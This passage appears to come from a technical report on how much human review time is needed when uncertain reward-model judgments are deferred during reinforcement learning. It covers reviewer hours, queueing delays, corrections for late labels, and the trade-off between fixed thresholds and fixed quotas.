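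Reward review involves similar hidden work. Someone has to settle disagreements between reviewers, and reviewers who must explain each verdict need time to write. A developer should therefore measure the total hours per usable label as well as the number of cases the automatic scorer handles without human review.

### Why deferred cases take longer

A system that handles 80% of cases automatically saves less than 80% of the reviewing time, because those cases are usually the quick ones. In Norway, the median reading took 25 seconds, but the mean was 41 seconds because some exams took much longer. If the easier half of the exams took 20 seconds each and the harder half took 62 seconds, the mean would still be 41 seconds, but removing the easier half would save only 24% of the reading time. Hovda and colleagues expect high-risk exams to take longer to read.

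Language models also take longer to judge uncertain cases. When Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain 24% of pairs from RewardBench to their LLM judge, the judging added 433 seconds to the reward model's own running time, compared with 254 seconds for the same number of random pairs. When they sent 42.5% of pairs, the difference shrank to 16%, since the larger selection included more pairs of ordinary difficulty.

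The evidence for people is less clear. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the first group of raters worked on all the sentences and completed 25.2 an hour. Later groups, who saw only sentences on which the AI had lower confidence, completed about 14 to 15. But when raters returned to the full set in the last round, they completed only 13 an hour, so harder sentences can't fully explain the slowdown. Most of the later groups also had AI output to read, which takes time. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

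### Reviewer hours for a training run

The longest-running use of a judge in the experiments of Xu and colleagues involved 21,363 verdicts. People would need about 850 hours to give that many at 25.2 an hour, or about 1,450 hours at 14.8 an hour. These rates come from checking single sentences, so they are only illustrative. Comparing two responses could take more or less time, depending on their length.

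The estimate is for one verdict per pair. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single verdict, as it was among the fact-checkers, but five verdicts per pair would raise the total to between 4,200 and 7,200 hours.

Reviewers would also have to keep pace with training. If the run lasted 48 hours, a developer would need 18 to 30 people working at all times to give just one verdict per pair.

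### Waiting times near full capacity

Even a team with enough hours in total can fall behind, because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary around an average. The average time from a case's arrival to its verdict is then

time to verdict = 1 / (cases the reviewer can finish per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

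Suppose a reviewer can finish 15 cases an hour, or one every four minutes, and the policy is updated every two minutes:

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of capacity used | Average time to verdict | Policy updates in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 8 minutes | 4 |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 10 |
| 13.5 | 90% | 40 minutes | 20 |
| 14.25 | 95% | 80 minutes | 40 |
| 14.85 | 99% | 6 hours 40 minutes | 200 |

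If a reviewer handles 15 cases an hour, increasing arrivals by a tenth, from 13.5 to 14.85 an hour, makes the average wait ten times as long. If 15 or more arrive each hour, the backlog grows for as long as training continues. Harder cases also lengthen the wait by slowing the reviewer. With 13.5 arrivals an hour, a drop in pace from 15 to 14 cases an hour raises the average wait from 40 minutes to two hours.

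Short waits therefore require spare capacity. To keep the average wait at 20 minutes, the reviewer must be idle a fifth of the time, so 1,450 hours of reviewing require about 1,800 paid hours. Real waits would often be longer than the formula predicts, because training produces rollouts in large batches and reviewers go home at night.

### Labels that arrive late

When a verdict arrives after the policy has changed, the standard correction multiplies its effect on the update by

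current probability of the response / probability when the policy produced it

Small changes in token probabilities can make this ratio very small or very large. If each token in a 500-token response has become 1% less likely, the response is 0.7% as likely as before, and the verdict has almost no effect. If each token has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 145, and a single old verdict could dominate the update. Common algorithms apply the correction to each token separately and limit its size, which keeps training stable but only partly corrects for the delay.

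A late label can still improve the reward model, although it reflects the policy's past behaviour. If 200 cases arrive per batch and reviewers can finish only 100, reviewing the oldest first makes the delay grow with each batch. Reviewing the newest first keeps the labels current but leaves half the cases unreviewed. The newest cases are usually more useful for training because they resemble what the policy will produce next. The developer can delete cases that have waited too long instead of paying someone to judge them.

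### Fixed thresholds and fixed quotas

Reviewers' workload depends on the deferral rule. A fixed threshold sends every case above a certain level of uncertainty to a reviewer, so the workload changes whenever the cases do. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a threshold of 1.30 sent 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the pairs in training. A developer who used the benchmark to decide how many reviewers to hire would have hired almost five times as many as training required. If the rates had been reversed, the reviewers would have been overwhelmed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also reports that the threshold had to be reset in live use.

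Smaller errors in the share of cases sent to people also matter when reviewers are busy. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks product photos for an online retailer and sends doubtful ones to people. They chose thresholds on one set of examples to keep human reviews within 20%, but on a second set the system sent 21.7% to people. Chance could explain the gap, but if reviewers were using 95% of their capacity at 20%, they would need 103% at 21.7%, and the backlog would keep growing. The paper counts every reviewed case as correct, so it can't show how such pressure would affect reviewers' verdicts.

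A fixed quota sends reviewers the same number of cases from each batch, starting with the most uncertain. This keeps the workload steady but leaves some uncertain cases unreviewed when the policy changes. In this invented example, each batch has 1,000 rollouts and reviewers can handle 100:

| Stage of training | Rollouts above the threshold | Added to the backlog under a fixed threshold | Uncertain rollouts left unreviewed under a quota |
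|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The policy finds a new style | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| The reward model has learned the style | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold, ten batches in the new style create a backlog of 2,000 cases, enough to occupy the reviewers for 20 batches. The quota avoids this backlog, but 200 doubtful rewards per batch go into training unchecked. If 30% of them are wrong, each batch adds 60 wrong rewards. In the last stage, the quota sends reviewers 60 rollouts that the threshold would not have sent. The developer could use those 60 reviews for random audits instead.

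The two rules work better together. The quota can determine how many rollouts people review, while the threshold determines which automatic scores are safe to use. Rollouts above the threshold that nobody has time to review get an advantage of zero, so the policy doesn't train on their doubtful rewards. In the middle stage, this means the policy learns nothing from 200 of the 1,000 rollouts.

Another option is a threshold that adjusts itself. Lyu and colleagues do this for computing costs when they train their router. They put a price on each use of a more expensive model and update it with

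new price = old price × e^(η × (spending − budget))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while spending is over budget and falls while it is under. A developer could apply the same formula to human reviews during reinforcement learning. With η = 1, a deferral rate of 30% and a budget of 10%, each update would raise the price of a review by 22%, until few enough cases were worth deferring. If η is too small, a backlog builds up before the price catches up. If it is too large, the workload swings between too much and too little.

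With a moving threshold or a quota, the number of reviews stays the same even when the policy becomes harder to judge. To detect that change, the developer should also record the share of rollouts that exceed the original threshold. If that share jumps from 10% to 30%, the policy has probably started to behave in ways that the reward models' training data didn't cover. Pausing training at that point leaves expensive computers idle, but it gives reviewers time to label the new behaviour before the policy learns more of it.
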